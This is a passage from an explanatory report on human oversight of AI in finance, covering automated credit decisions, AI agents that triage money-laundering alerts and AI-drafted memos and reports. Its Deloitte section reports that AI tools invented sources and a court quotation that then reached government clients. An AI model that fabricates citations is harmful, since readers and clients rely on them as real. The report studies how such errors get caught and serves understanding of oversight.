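The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU and has since replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as someone's finances.

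The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can do so by regulation. Chambers, in an article about hiring, interprets the requirement to mean that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. On that reading, an underwriter who reads the file and sometimes overrules the score would meet the requirement, but an employee who only explains refusals to customers, as at some of the ECB's banks, would not.

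The larger change is to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A UK lender generally no longer needs the applicant's consent or another special ground to refuse a loan automatically. Tighter limits still apply if the lender uses especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

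The safeguards are similar to those in the EU. The lender has to tell the applicant about the automated decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to decisions made before then. The UK data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance the following month. That guidance will matter a great deal to lenders, because it is hard to tell from the Act alone whether human involvement is meaningful or just rubber-stamping.

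### The EU's AI Act and its delayed duties

The EU's AI Act regulates both the scoring system and the decision. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use of AI. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

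The lender must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this year's changes to the Act kept the competence requirement. But the Act doesn't require an underwriter to approve every loan, so a lender could probably comply with human-on-the-loop oversight.

The AI Act exempts AI for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, and the banks in the ECB's workshops mostly expected their fraud models to be exempt. The exemption makes sense for card payments, where a person couldn't review the decision in time anyway, but it is harder to defend for loans. If a fraud model wrongly flags an application as identity theft, the applicant loses the loan just as she would with a low credit score. She may still have rights under the GDPR, but the AI Act's oversight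 duty wouldn't cover the fraud model.

None of the high-risk duties apply to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date for creditworthiness assessment is 2 December 2027. That date is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready, so lenders shouldn't count on another delay.

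Systems already in use can stay exempt even longer. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act covers a private lender's existing high-risk system only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. A bank that launches a scoring model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the oversight duty for as long as it keeps the model. But lenders have to update their models as the economy changes, so how long the exemption lasts depends largely on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a significant design change.

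Banks also answer to banking supervisors, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. According to Linklaters, the European Banking Authority compared the Act with existing banking and payment law, found no contradictions, and saw no need for new guidelines.

### The US requires reasons but no reviewer

US law on credit refusals is largely the same whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can request them. A reason such as "too many recent applications for credit" would be specific enough, but saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't.

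The applicant has no general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. She can correct a mistake in her credit report and apply again, or ask the lender to take another look, but the lender can say no.

A US applicant is therefore more likely to be told the reason for a refusal without asking, while an EU or UK applicant has a better chance of getting a person to look at her case. Knowing the reason is enough if the problem is a wrong entry in her credit report. It helps much less if the data are correct but misleading, for instance if she missed payments three years ago while in hospital. She then needs someone who can listen to her explanation and act on it.

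### Whether underwriters improve on the model

A right to a human reviewer is more useful if human reviewers make good decisions. The strongest evidence for automation comes from car loans. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring. Profits appeared to rise by roughly $1,000 per loan, about half from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to safer ones. This wasn't an experiment, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

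*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) had a better design. One of the ten largest car lenders randomly assigned 140,000 applications to either human underwriters or an automated system. Random assignment should have made the two groups of applicants nearly identical on average, so any difference in results should be due to the underwriting.

The automated system's loans made 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans and defaulted 6.8% less often. The 6.8% appears to be relative, so if 10% of the underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the machine's would have. The machine's loans also carried higher interest rates, so some of the lender's extra profit came from borrowers who paid more. The result shows that automation was better for the lender, but not necessarily for customers.

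According to the study's published version, human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters fell behind on riskier and more complex loans, while the machine's performance stayed relatively stable. This calls into question lenders' usual practice of referring difficult applications to people, because the underwriters in this study did worst on those.

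The gap has at least two possible explanations. Underwriters may find it hard to weigh many risk factors at once, and the lender gave them guidelines that simplified factors such as credit score and income. They may also have interests of their own, and the gap was wider at cut-offs where these were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter under pressure to hit a monthly target might approve a doubtful loan that the lender would rather refuse.

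But the experiment compared people against a machine. It didn't test underwriters who see the machine's score and can override it, which is closer to how a referral works.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested this with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores to a large group of lenders, who used them in monthly credit decisions. The researchers designed a slider that let lenders adjust the score using their own judgement, and randomly gave it to half of them.

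The lenders with the slider departed from the credit limits that the model recommended. According to *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021), late payment fell by more after these departures, and customers placed bigger orders. If discretion had only made lenders more generous, late payment would probably have gone up. Together, these results suggest that lenders had useful information that the model lacked.

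Unlike a bank that makes small consumer loans, these lenders gave trade credit, which lets business customers buy goods now and pay later. A supplier may have dealt with a customer for years and know that the customer has just won a big contract. An underwriter who has never met a loan applicant usually has no such knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that discretion can help, but weak evidence that it would help with a €5,000 personal loan.

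Newer work supports the idea that people add value mainly when they have information the model lacks. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit, beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned, when their decisions used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database, such as an owner's explanation for a bad year. They added less when their own interests were more likely to conflict with the company's.

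According to slides on the study, people made all the company's lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and AI made them all from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought loan officers back to decide with the AI's advice. It presumably thought they were worth their salaries, although a lender can have other reasons to want people involved, such as pressure from regulators.

How lenders instruct their reviewers also seems to matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically. The university is reporting on its own researcher's work, but the finding is plausible, since a reviewer who always agrees with the model can't correct it.

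These studies are broadly compatible. The machine did better in the car-loan experiment, where underwriters worked largely from standard data and simplified guidelines, while people helped when they could add information the score lacked. A lender might therefore do better to refer applicants partly by whether they have something to explain, instead of sending underwriters every middling score. An applicant who has just changed jobs could be worth a phone call, but one with a middling score and nothing unusual in her file probably isn't. Small consumer loans tend to resemble the second case.

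The case for automation is weaker when the economy changes suddenly. A local underwriter might know that a town's largest factory closed last week, but a model trained on years of steady employment won't reflect it. So even a lender that automates every small loan needs people who watch the results and can stop the model. Many banks aren't ready to do this. In the SAS and Microsoft survey, only 19% monitored model drift in real time, and 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed its limits.

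## Money-laundering alerts that staff must judge

Unlike a card or loan decision, a money-laundering check has nobody waiting for its result, so a bank can let a payment through in a fraction of a second and have an investigator review it weeks later.

Money laundering means making money from crime look legitimate. Suppose a student lets a gang use his bank account. Over six weeks, 19 strangers send him between €200 and €900 each, and within hours of every transfer he spends most of the money on gift cards at a supermarket. The bank approves each purchase because the card isn't stolen, the PIN is correct and the account has enough money. The purchases look suspicious only when compared with the transfers.

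Banks look for such patterns through ongoing monitoring, which the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA (2026), describes as keeping customer information up to date and monitoring transactions over time. Most payment providers do this monitoring mainly after the payment, according to the Electronic Money Association's *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026). The association, a trade body, argues that earlier checks would delay legitimate payments and that some risks show up only in patterns or later information. Its members have an interest in avoiding stricter checks before payment, but the second reason is hard to dispute, since no one could have recognised the student's pattern from his first gift card.

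Monitoring may lead a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), telling the authorities what it saw and why that seemed suspicious. UK banks send these to the National Crime Agency, and US banks to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank doesn't have to prove a crime. It generally may not tell the customer about the report, so she can't appeal against it, and any human review has to happen inside the bank.

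### From alert to report

AI can now do part of the work at every step, though few banks use it for all of them.

| Step | What AI can do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Score customers or transactions for signs of laundering | Which risks to look for and where to set the cut-off |
| Alert | Rank alerts, or group those about one customer | How many alerts staff will read |
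| First-level triage | Recommend closing an alert or, at some firms, close it | Whether there is an obvious innocent explanation |
| Investigation | Gather and summarise the evidence | Whether the explanation is believable and what else to ask |
| Decision to report | Draft the report's narrative | Whether to file it |

Google Cloud (2023), which sells monitoring software, says that more than 95% of alerts turn out to be false positives at first review and about 98% never lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). At that rate, staff open about 50 alerts for every SAR they file. The cause is the same base-rate effect as with card fraud.

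If an alert isn't dismissed at triage, an investigator collects the customer's identity files, account history, login data and previous alerts, and information about the other party to the payment. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) calls this work and the writing-up the most expensive part of the process. It is also the easiest part to give to a generative model, because a person can check a summary against the records. It is much harder to judge whether the student is telling the truth when he says the 19 people who paid him were friends paying him back for a holiday.

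### HSBC's model finds more with fewer alerts

Banks have been slower to adopt AI for money-laundering monitoring than for fraud prevention. An undated survey by Chartis Research found that just over 20% of banks had AI fully in use for this monitoring, compared with one in three for fraud prevention.

HSBC, an early adopter of AI for detecting money laundering, originally relied on fixed rules, then added a model that scored the rules' alerts to decide which ones a person should investigate. A model used this way can remove false alerts, but it can't find laundering that the rules missed. HSBC then made the model its main way of detecting crime, according to Nish Ranatunga, the bank's head of financial crime risk models, in *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025).

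HSBC built the new system, Dynamic Risk Assessment, with Google and launched it in the UK in 2021. Katkov's *HSBC* (2023), a profile by the research firm Celent, describes how it works. Every month the system analyses the previous 24 months of UK activity, covering 8 billion transactions across 63 million accounts. Each analysis takes a few days, compared with about a month on the old system. The model traces money across several accounts, which has helped the bank find networks of money mules. It also detected misuse of business loans, although nobody had designed a model for that. Investigators see details behind each alert, which gives them a head start on the investigation.

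HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* reports that the bank found two to four times more financial crime, with 60% fewer false positives. Google Cloud's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, says HSBC measured both results itself. In 2025, Ranatunga cited more than twice as many suspicious activity reports (SARs) as under the old rules.

HSBC's page applies the 60% figure to false positives, while HSBC's account on Google Cloud's blog applies it to all alerts. Suppose the old system produced 100 alerts, of which five were truly suspicious, and the new one finds two to four times as many suspicious cases.

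| | Old system | 60% fewer false positives | 60% fewer alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious cases found | 5 | 10 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| False positives | 95 | 38 | 20 to 30 |
| Total alerts | 100 | 48 to 58 | 40 |

On either version, investigators would go from finding something in one alert out of 20 to at least one out of five. That would be a large improvement, but HSBC compared the model with its own old system, and both HSBC and Google benefit from good results. A SAR records only a suspicion, so twice as many SARs doesn't necessarily mean the bank caught twice as much crime. HSBC does require the model to outperform the existing system in each new country before it goes live there.

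Investigators at HSBC still judge money-laundering alerts, but the bank checks about 980 million transactions a month, and no employee reads the vast majority of them. The most common fully automated decision in money-laundering monitoring is to raise no alert.

### Agents that prepare cases and agents that decide them

Newer systems use generative AI after the alert. The banking software company FIS built an agent on Anthropic's Claude models and made it available to US banks in October 2026. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design it, is deploying it, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026).

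The agent first compares the alert with what is normal for that customer. In FIS's example, it distinguishes a seasonal rise in cash deposits from deposits deliberately kept below the federal reporting threshold. The agent then gathers the evidence, recommends an outcome and drafts the SAR narrative, linking each statement to its source. An analyst must confirm the outcome before a case can close, so this is a human-in-the-loop system.

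Amalgamated projects that first-level reviews will take over 90% less time and deeper investigations about 98% less, but it hasn't measured these savings in live use. The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks' transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* reports that the consultancy McKinsey says it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, so the 98% projection looks optimistic.

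If the projection came true, an investigation that now takes eight hours would take about ten minutes. In that time, an analyst could follow several links and confirm that the quoted payments exist, but would be unlikely to notice a relevant account that the agent never opened. McKinsey found that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists. That completeness reduces the risk of routine omissions, but a checklist is less useful for detecting a new kind of laundering.

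Starling Bank in the UK appears to have gone further. Its agent receives an alert, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds. Starling hasn't disclosed how much people review those decisions, The Paypers notes, so some may be fully automated. This matters more than usual at Starling because the FCA fined it around €34 million in 2024 over its financial crime controls. One failing was that the bank had no formal method for testing its screening systems.

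Madhu Nadig, co-founder of the software company Flagright, says in PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that an AI agent can cut an analyst's time per alert from about five minutes to one. At that rate, a backlog of 100,000 alerts would still take almost 1,700 hours to review. Nadig says agents that close low-risk alerts by themselves could clear the backlog in minutes.

### What the rules say about closing alerts without a person

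The EU's draft rules address automatic closure of alerts most directly. AMLA's draft guidelines of June 2026 would allow it only if automated analysis finds no suspicious or unusual activity and no other material sign of risk, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026). This condition is somewhat circular, since the same system may both analyse an alert and close it. It therefore matters a lot that the draft also requires firms to test their monitoring regularly and be able to explain it to supervisors. AMLA planned to publish the final text by the end of 2026, and the regulation behind it applies from 10 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead* (2026).

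The UK is relying on guidance. In October 2026 the FCA proposed changes to its Financial Crime Guide under which firms that use AI must keep appropriate governance and oversight, with testing in proportion to the risk. The Guide gives examples of good and poor practice and doesn't create rules, but Legal 500's *Financial Crime Update* (2026) notes that the FCA expects firms to consider it.

In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, considers AI that closes alerts a higher-risk use. In its November 2026 framework for examiners, the OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click", according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026). The framework adds no legal requirements, but a bank that fails to report suspicious activity can break the Bank Secrecy Act whether a person or an AI agent closed the alert.

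US banks also don't have to document a decision not to file a SAR, as FinCEN confirmed in guidance covered by Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*. This saves work on the many cases that don't lead to a SAR. But if a bank doesn't record its reasons, a later reviewer will find it harder to tell whether the decision was sensible.

### When nobody reads the low scores

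Automatic filtering went badly wrong at Bank of America. FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion in October 2026, and the bank admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act (Legal 500, *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America*, 2026).

The bank's monitoring system assigned points to alerts, grouped them by customer, and opened a case only if a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Some high-risk factors were worth a single point, so a customer could have set off 19 such alerts in a year without an investigator seeing any of them. The bank initially set the 20-point cut-off by judgement and kept it until December 2023.

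The bank's own tests had shown the problem. When staff investigated groups of alerts just below 20 points, 38% to 45% led to a SAR. That is about 20 times Google's industry figure of 2%, although Google counted single alerts rather than groups. In 2023 a senior executive had a manager repeat an unfavourable test, and the second version concluded that the system was "working as intended". After the bank lowered the cut-off, it reviewed old cases and found nearly 8,900 SARs it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion.

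The bank expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require about 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). Each additional person would handle about 21 investigations a month, or roughly one per working day. If 40% of the investigations led to a SAR, each report would take two and a half days of work, which seems clearly worthwhile for cases just below the old cut-off. If only 2% did, each report would take 50 days, and the same investigators could probably do more good elsewhere.

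A bank therefore has good reason to leave some alerts unread. Bank of America erred by keeping a cut-off that its own tests had shown was too high. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs, apparently less than its $1.2 billion fine.

Across the industry, missed crime is probably the larger problem. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites an Interpol figure that financial firms detect only about 2% of criminal money flows. Any estimate of undetected crime is rough, but even if firms detected ten times that share, they would still miss most of these flows.

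### Sampling the alerts that a machine closed

Unlike card fraud, successful laundering has no victim who complains to the bank. The bank will therefore discover a wrongly closed alert only if someone reopens it or the police ask about the customer.

Suppose a system closes 10,000 alerts a month, and analysts take five minutes to read one.

| Closed alerts read, chosen at random | Time needed | Wrongly closed alerts that could remain if the sample contains none |
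|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 hours | up to about 100 |
| 3,000 | 250 hours | up to about 8 |
| 10,000 | 833 hours | 0, if the analysts make no mistakes |

The last column uses 95% confidence. If there were more wrongly closed alerts than it shows, a random sample would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time. Checking a sample of 300 takes little work and would reveal a serious fault, but finding no errors in it can't show that the system misses almost nothing.

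A bank can find more missed cases in the same hours by reviewing extra alerts that scored just below the cut-off, where missed cases were common at Bank of America. It should still review a random sample of the lowest-scoring alerts, because a model can give a very low score to a laundering method that was not in its training data. These reviews also provide new training data. Without them, a model trained on investigators' decisions gets no correction on the alerts it closes itself.

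Sampling closed alerts can't reveal payments that never entered the monitoring system, because those payments produce no alerts. Penningtons' *Recent FCA financial crime enforcement actions* describes how Metro Bank in the UK failed to monitor over 60 million transactions worth more than £51 billion. One of the bank's failings was not checking that the data going into the system were complete. To find such gaps, staff have to compare the payments in the bank's own records with those that reached the monitoring system.

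## Reports, memos and client notes drafted by AI and checked by staff

An AI-drafted client email, loan memo or report does little harm until someone uses it, so a business can have an employee review it before it goes out. Most of this work is therefore human-in-the-loop, at least formally. The protection this gives depends on how thoroughly the employee checks the draft. Reading it through may take two minutes, while checking every statement can take hours.

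### An adviser's meeting notes

One of the better-documented review procedures is at the US bank Morgan Stanley, whose tool Debrief writes up meetings between financial advisers and their clients. Morgan Stanley (2024) launched it in June 2024, and about 15,000 advisers now have access, according to Celent's *Morgan Stanley Wealth Management* (2025). It works like this:

1. The client agrees to a recording of the Zoom meeting.
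2. Afterwards, Debrief transcribes the recording using OpenAI's models and drafts a summary, a list of action items and an email to the client.
3. The adviser receives a link to the notes, reads them and edits them if needed.
4. The adviser clicks one button to turn the action items into tasks for staff, and another to prepare the email.
5. The adviser decides whether to send the email. Debrief saves a note in Salesforce, where the firm keeps its client records.

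The client receives an email only if the adviser chooses to send it. Neither Celent nor Morgan Stanley says whether the adviser has to approve the saved note before it enters the client's record. A mistake in the note could last for years. If it wrongly records that the client is comfortable with large losses, a colleague who takes over the account might recommend riskier investments.

The adviser was in the meeting, so they are unusually well placed to review these drafts. They may spot a wrong statement from memory, but they can more easily miss something Debrief left out. Replaying the whole recording would settle any doubt, but would take longer than the 30 minutes that Celent says the tool saves per one-hour meeting.

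A shorter check would still leave most of the time savings. Morgan Stanley's advisers hold about a million Zoom calls a year, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Bay Area. If Debrief saved 30 minutes on each call, that would be 500,000 hours a year, and an extra five minutes of checking per call would take up about 83,000 of those hours. The real savings are probably smaller, since not every call lasts an hour.

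Lawyers disagree about how much of this material firms should keep. *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) suggests that brokers treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default, which generally means keeping them for at least three years. The law firm Cooley warns investment advisers against keeping everything, because keeping transcripts that the rules don't require gives examiners more to scrutinise and earns the firm no credit.

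The most useful record of human review is the AI's draft alongside the version the adviser sent. A single unchanged draft may simply have been correct, but if an adviser has sent 200 drafts in a row without changing a word, a supervisor has good reason to ask whether the adviser reads them.

### Credit memos have to show a person's judgement

When a company applies for a large loan, bank staff write a credit memo that sets out the company's finances, the risks and the proposed terms. A credit committee or senior officer uses the memo to decide whether to approve the loan. AI tools now summarise the borrower's documents, flag possible problems and help draft the memo.

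According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), the credit memo should explain why the loan makes sense, which risks matter most, how the bank will limit them and why the terms fit. The credit file as a whole should show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision, which an accurate summary of the borrower's data doesn't do.

Suppose a company owes €40 million and earned €8 million last year. It argues that €2 million of its costs came from a one-off restructuring, so its normal earnings are €10 million. The AI draft reports debt of four times earnings, below the bank's limit of 4.5. Every figure matches the company's documents. But a banker who has followed the company knows it has had a "one-off" restructuring in each of the past four years. Its debt is five times the €8 million it earned, which is over the limit.

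The file should record which earnings figure the banker used and why. If the borrower later defaults, someone will probably ask what the AI tool reviewed, what it ignored or assumed, and where a person exercised judgement. Legal 500 also recommends checking whether staff can override the tool and whether the bank tracks those overrides.

A well-argued memo used to be decent evidence that a banker had thought about the loan, because someone had to write the argument. It is weaker evidence now that a model can draft it. A committee can still ask the banker to defend the memo in person, without AI.

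Banks can also come to rely on these tools without deciding to. In an example from Legal 500, a bank buys software to put financial statements into a standard format. The software then flags loan terms that the borrower is close to breaching, and later drafts parts of the memo. Eventually the bank's risk ratings change with the software's output, although nobody has updated the credit policy or tested the software for that purpose.

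### What a reviewer can find

"Review" can mean reading a draft, recalculating its figures or checking them against the source records. For example, the email about the hypothetical bank customer's savings might say they had fallen 4.2%, from €50,000 to €47,500. Someone reading quickly would accept that sentence. Recalculating would show that the figures are inconsistent, because a fall of €2,500 is 5%, but not which figure is wrong. To find out, the adviser would have to open the account statement. If it gave the balance as €47,900, the 4.2% would be right and the €47,500 wrong.

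| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reading for sense | Contradictions, an unsuitable tone, claims the reader knows are false | Plausible inventions and slightly wrong figures |
| Tracing claims to sources | Invented sources, false quotations, miscopied figures | Mistakes in the source, and facts the draft leaves out |
| Recalculating figures | Wrong totals and percentages | Correct sums based on wrong inputs |
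| Approval by a second person | Whatever that person checks, including breaches of the firm's rules | Anything neither person checks |
| Sampling | Faults that recur in many documents | Rare errors, and any error in a document nobody opens |

To trace a claim, the reviewer has to confirm that the source exists and then read enough of it to see whether it supports the claim. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the source and check which important points are missing from the draft.

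A second approver adds less than it appears to if both people only check that the draft makes sense. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking. Automation bias can weaken any of these checks, though a reviewer who adds up the numbers is less likely to miss a wrong total than one who only reads them.

Staff may also misjudge whether customers will understand a text. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI In UK Financial Services* (2026), the UK's FCA gave an example in October 2026 of a firm that used AI to improve its replies to complaints and first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than box-ticking.

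### How much output staff check

The best-known figures on how often businesses check generative output come from McKinsey's *The state of AI* (March 2025). Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its output before use. A similar share said employees checked 20% or less of it. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say that employees reviewed everything.

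McKinsey collected these figures from 16 to 31 July 2024, when Debrief was a few weeks old. The 1,491 participants, from 101 countries, described their own organisations, and some may not have known what colleagues in other departments did. The question also covered chatbot replies and marketing images, so the 27% doesn't apply specifically to reports and memos, and it doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the output.

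McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (2026). It found that 47% of respondents' organisations were rolling out chatbots across the business, but the report's text gives no new figure for checking output. The UK regulators' 2026 survey found that human approval was common, but not what share of output it covered. The share of AI-written text that staff check today is therefore unknown. It could easily have fallen since 2024, because the amount of text has grown and reading it still takes time.

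### When a second person must approve

For brokers in the US, whether a second person has to approve a message depends largely on how many people receive it. The rule comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body. Its Rule 2210 divides written messages to retail investors, mostly ordinary individuals, into two groups:

- **Correspondence** goes to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 days. The firm has to supervise it but doesn't have to approve each message beforehand, so it can review a sample afterwards.
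- **A retail communication** goes to more than 25 within 30 days. A qualified supervisor, called a principal, generally has to approve it before use, and the firm has to record who did so. There are exceptions, for instance for posts in interactive online forums.

An adviser at a US broker could therefore send one client an AI-drafted explanation of her losses without a principal's approval. If the adviser sent the same text to 40 clients that week, a principal would normally have to approve it first. The extra check makes sense because a mistake would mislead 40 people.

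Generative AI makes the dividing line harder to apply. A tool can turn one explanation into 40 slightly different emails, each with the client's own name and holdings. If each email counts as separate correspondence, no principal has to see any of them before they are sent, even though an error in the shared text would reach every client. A cautious firm would have a principal approve that text.

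Rule 2210 requires messages to be fair and balanced, but it doesn't require the principal to trace every figure to its source. A principal who approves dozens of messages a day may only check that they make sense.

FINRA hasn't written a separate approval rule for AI. Its latest annual oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, has a new section on generative AI, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025). FINRA warns there that using the technology can trigger existing rules on supervision, communications, recordkeeping and fair dealing (DLA Piper, 2025). It expects firms to adapt their written supervisory procedures where necessary. It also urged firms to test for accuracy and bias and to log prompts and outputs, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda*. The most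 common use FINRA found was summarising documents and extracting information from them.

FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. The obligations may still change. FINRA is considering giving firms more leeway in how they contact customers, and in September 2026 a coalition of state regulators urged it to watch AI-written communications more closely, according to *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026).

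### Deloitte's invented references

In August 2025 a university researcher found invented sources in a report by the consultancy Deloitte Australia. Staff at Deloitte and at the government's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which commissioned the report and paid about A$440,000 for it, had already checked the text. The report examined a computer system that penalizes welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations.

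DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse the system's code. According to a letter from the firm in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*, Deloitte's team also used AI near the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, using a list of sources.

Having a model complete a citation is much riskier than having it format one, because the model has to supply a missing title, year or page number and may make one up. Formatting only involves rearranging details that are already there.

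The journalist's enquiries to DEWR described several kinds of error:

- The report cited books and articles that didn't exist and credited them to real academics. One was a book on Australia's welfare agency, supposedly by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford.
- It gave a real article by Terry Carney the wrong title and used it to support a point about software design. The article is about the conditions attached to welfare payments.
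- It quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs. It also misspelled her name and gave the case a number that belonged to an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte said in its letter that it had trained the team to review all AI output against source materials. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

DEWR's check was also too narrow. *Documents Released Under FOI*, published by DEWR, shows that an official sent Deloitte 12 comments on the footnotes and references on 1 July 2025, three days before the date of the final report. Nine were about broken links and three about page numbers, and the official described them as formatting issues. Checking links couldn't expose the invented books and articles, because the report cited them without links.

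Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the Crawford book first. He had never heard of it, and its title suggested a subject outside Crawford's field, according to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story published by Castanet. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. Only a reader who knows the field well can catch an invented source this way, by reading for sense. Rudge thought the false quotation was more serious than the invented books, because the report was in effect auditing whether the department followed the law.

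DEWR later checked the references. Its table has 85 entries for the report's first 88 footnotes and marks 32 entries as needing review. Many of the problems were small, such as a wrong year. But in 16 entries, staff couldn't find the cited work or concluded that it didn't exist, though some of these entries repeated the same title. Checking ten of the 85 entries at random before publication would have had about a 90% chance of turning up at least one of the 16. Checking all 85 at five minutes each would have taken about seven hours, which is little work for a A$440,000 report.

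The table also lists replacement sources, apparently from Deloitte. The suggested replacement for an invented article about social security was a real article about the office of Australia's information commissioner. If a writer can swap a source for one on a different subject, the original claim probably didn't come from a source. Deloitte maintained that its corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations. That may be right for the parts based on its analysis of the code, but is less convincing for legal arguments that relied on the invented works.

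### Refunds, new contract terms and a second report

Deloitte sent DEWR a corrected version on 26 September 2025, after a review under its chief risk officer. DEWR had asked for the final instalment back (A$97,587, about 22% of the fee) in a letter that appears in another release, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*. In the letter, DEWR also complained that nobody had told it AI was the cause of the errors, and noted that Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

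Deloitte repaid the money. In a letter of apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In an earlier letter, it had said that its review followed its policies but missed some errors. The partner responsible is leaving the firm, according to HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company*.

Governments have responded mainly through their contracts. Australia planned clauses that keep consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use generative AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador now makes bidders disclose whether they intend to use AI, according to paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The province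 acted after false citations turned up in two reports, one by Deloitte Canada.

Clients who are told that a report used AI know to be careful, but someone still has to check the work. Deloitte disclosed its use of generative AI in a 2026 report for Western Australia on merging three universities, but the report still had fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). People online found the errors, and the state government ordered changes, according to *Revise and resubmit* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

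UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, gives two of the incorrect sums. Deloitte's report added costs of A$514 million and A$145 million and got A$399 million instead of A$659 million. It also gave the sum of A$396 million and A$116 million as A$823 million instead of A$512 million. It isn't clear whether AI caused these mistakes, since people get sums wrong too. Recalculating would have caught both in seconds, and a careful reader could have spotted the first without a calculator because the total is smaller than one of the costs.

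The state government said it had been told the errors didn't affect the report's modelling or conclusions. It still demanded the full A$166,000 fee back and suspended Deloitte from most state government work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

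## Chatbots whose answers reach customers unread

An adviser can read an AI-drafted email before sending it, but most chatbots reply to customers without an employee reading the reply first. In this respect, a chatbot's reply is more like a card authorisation than a credit memo.

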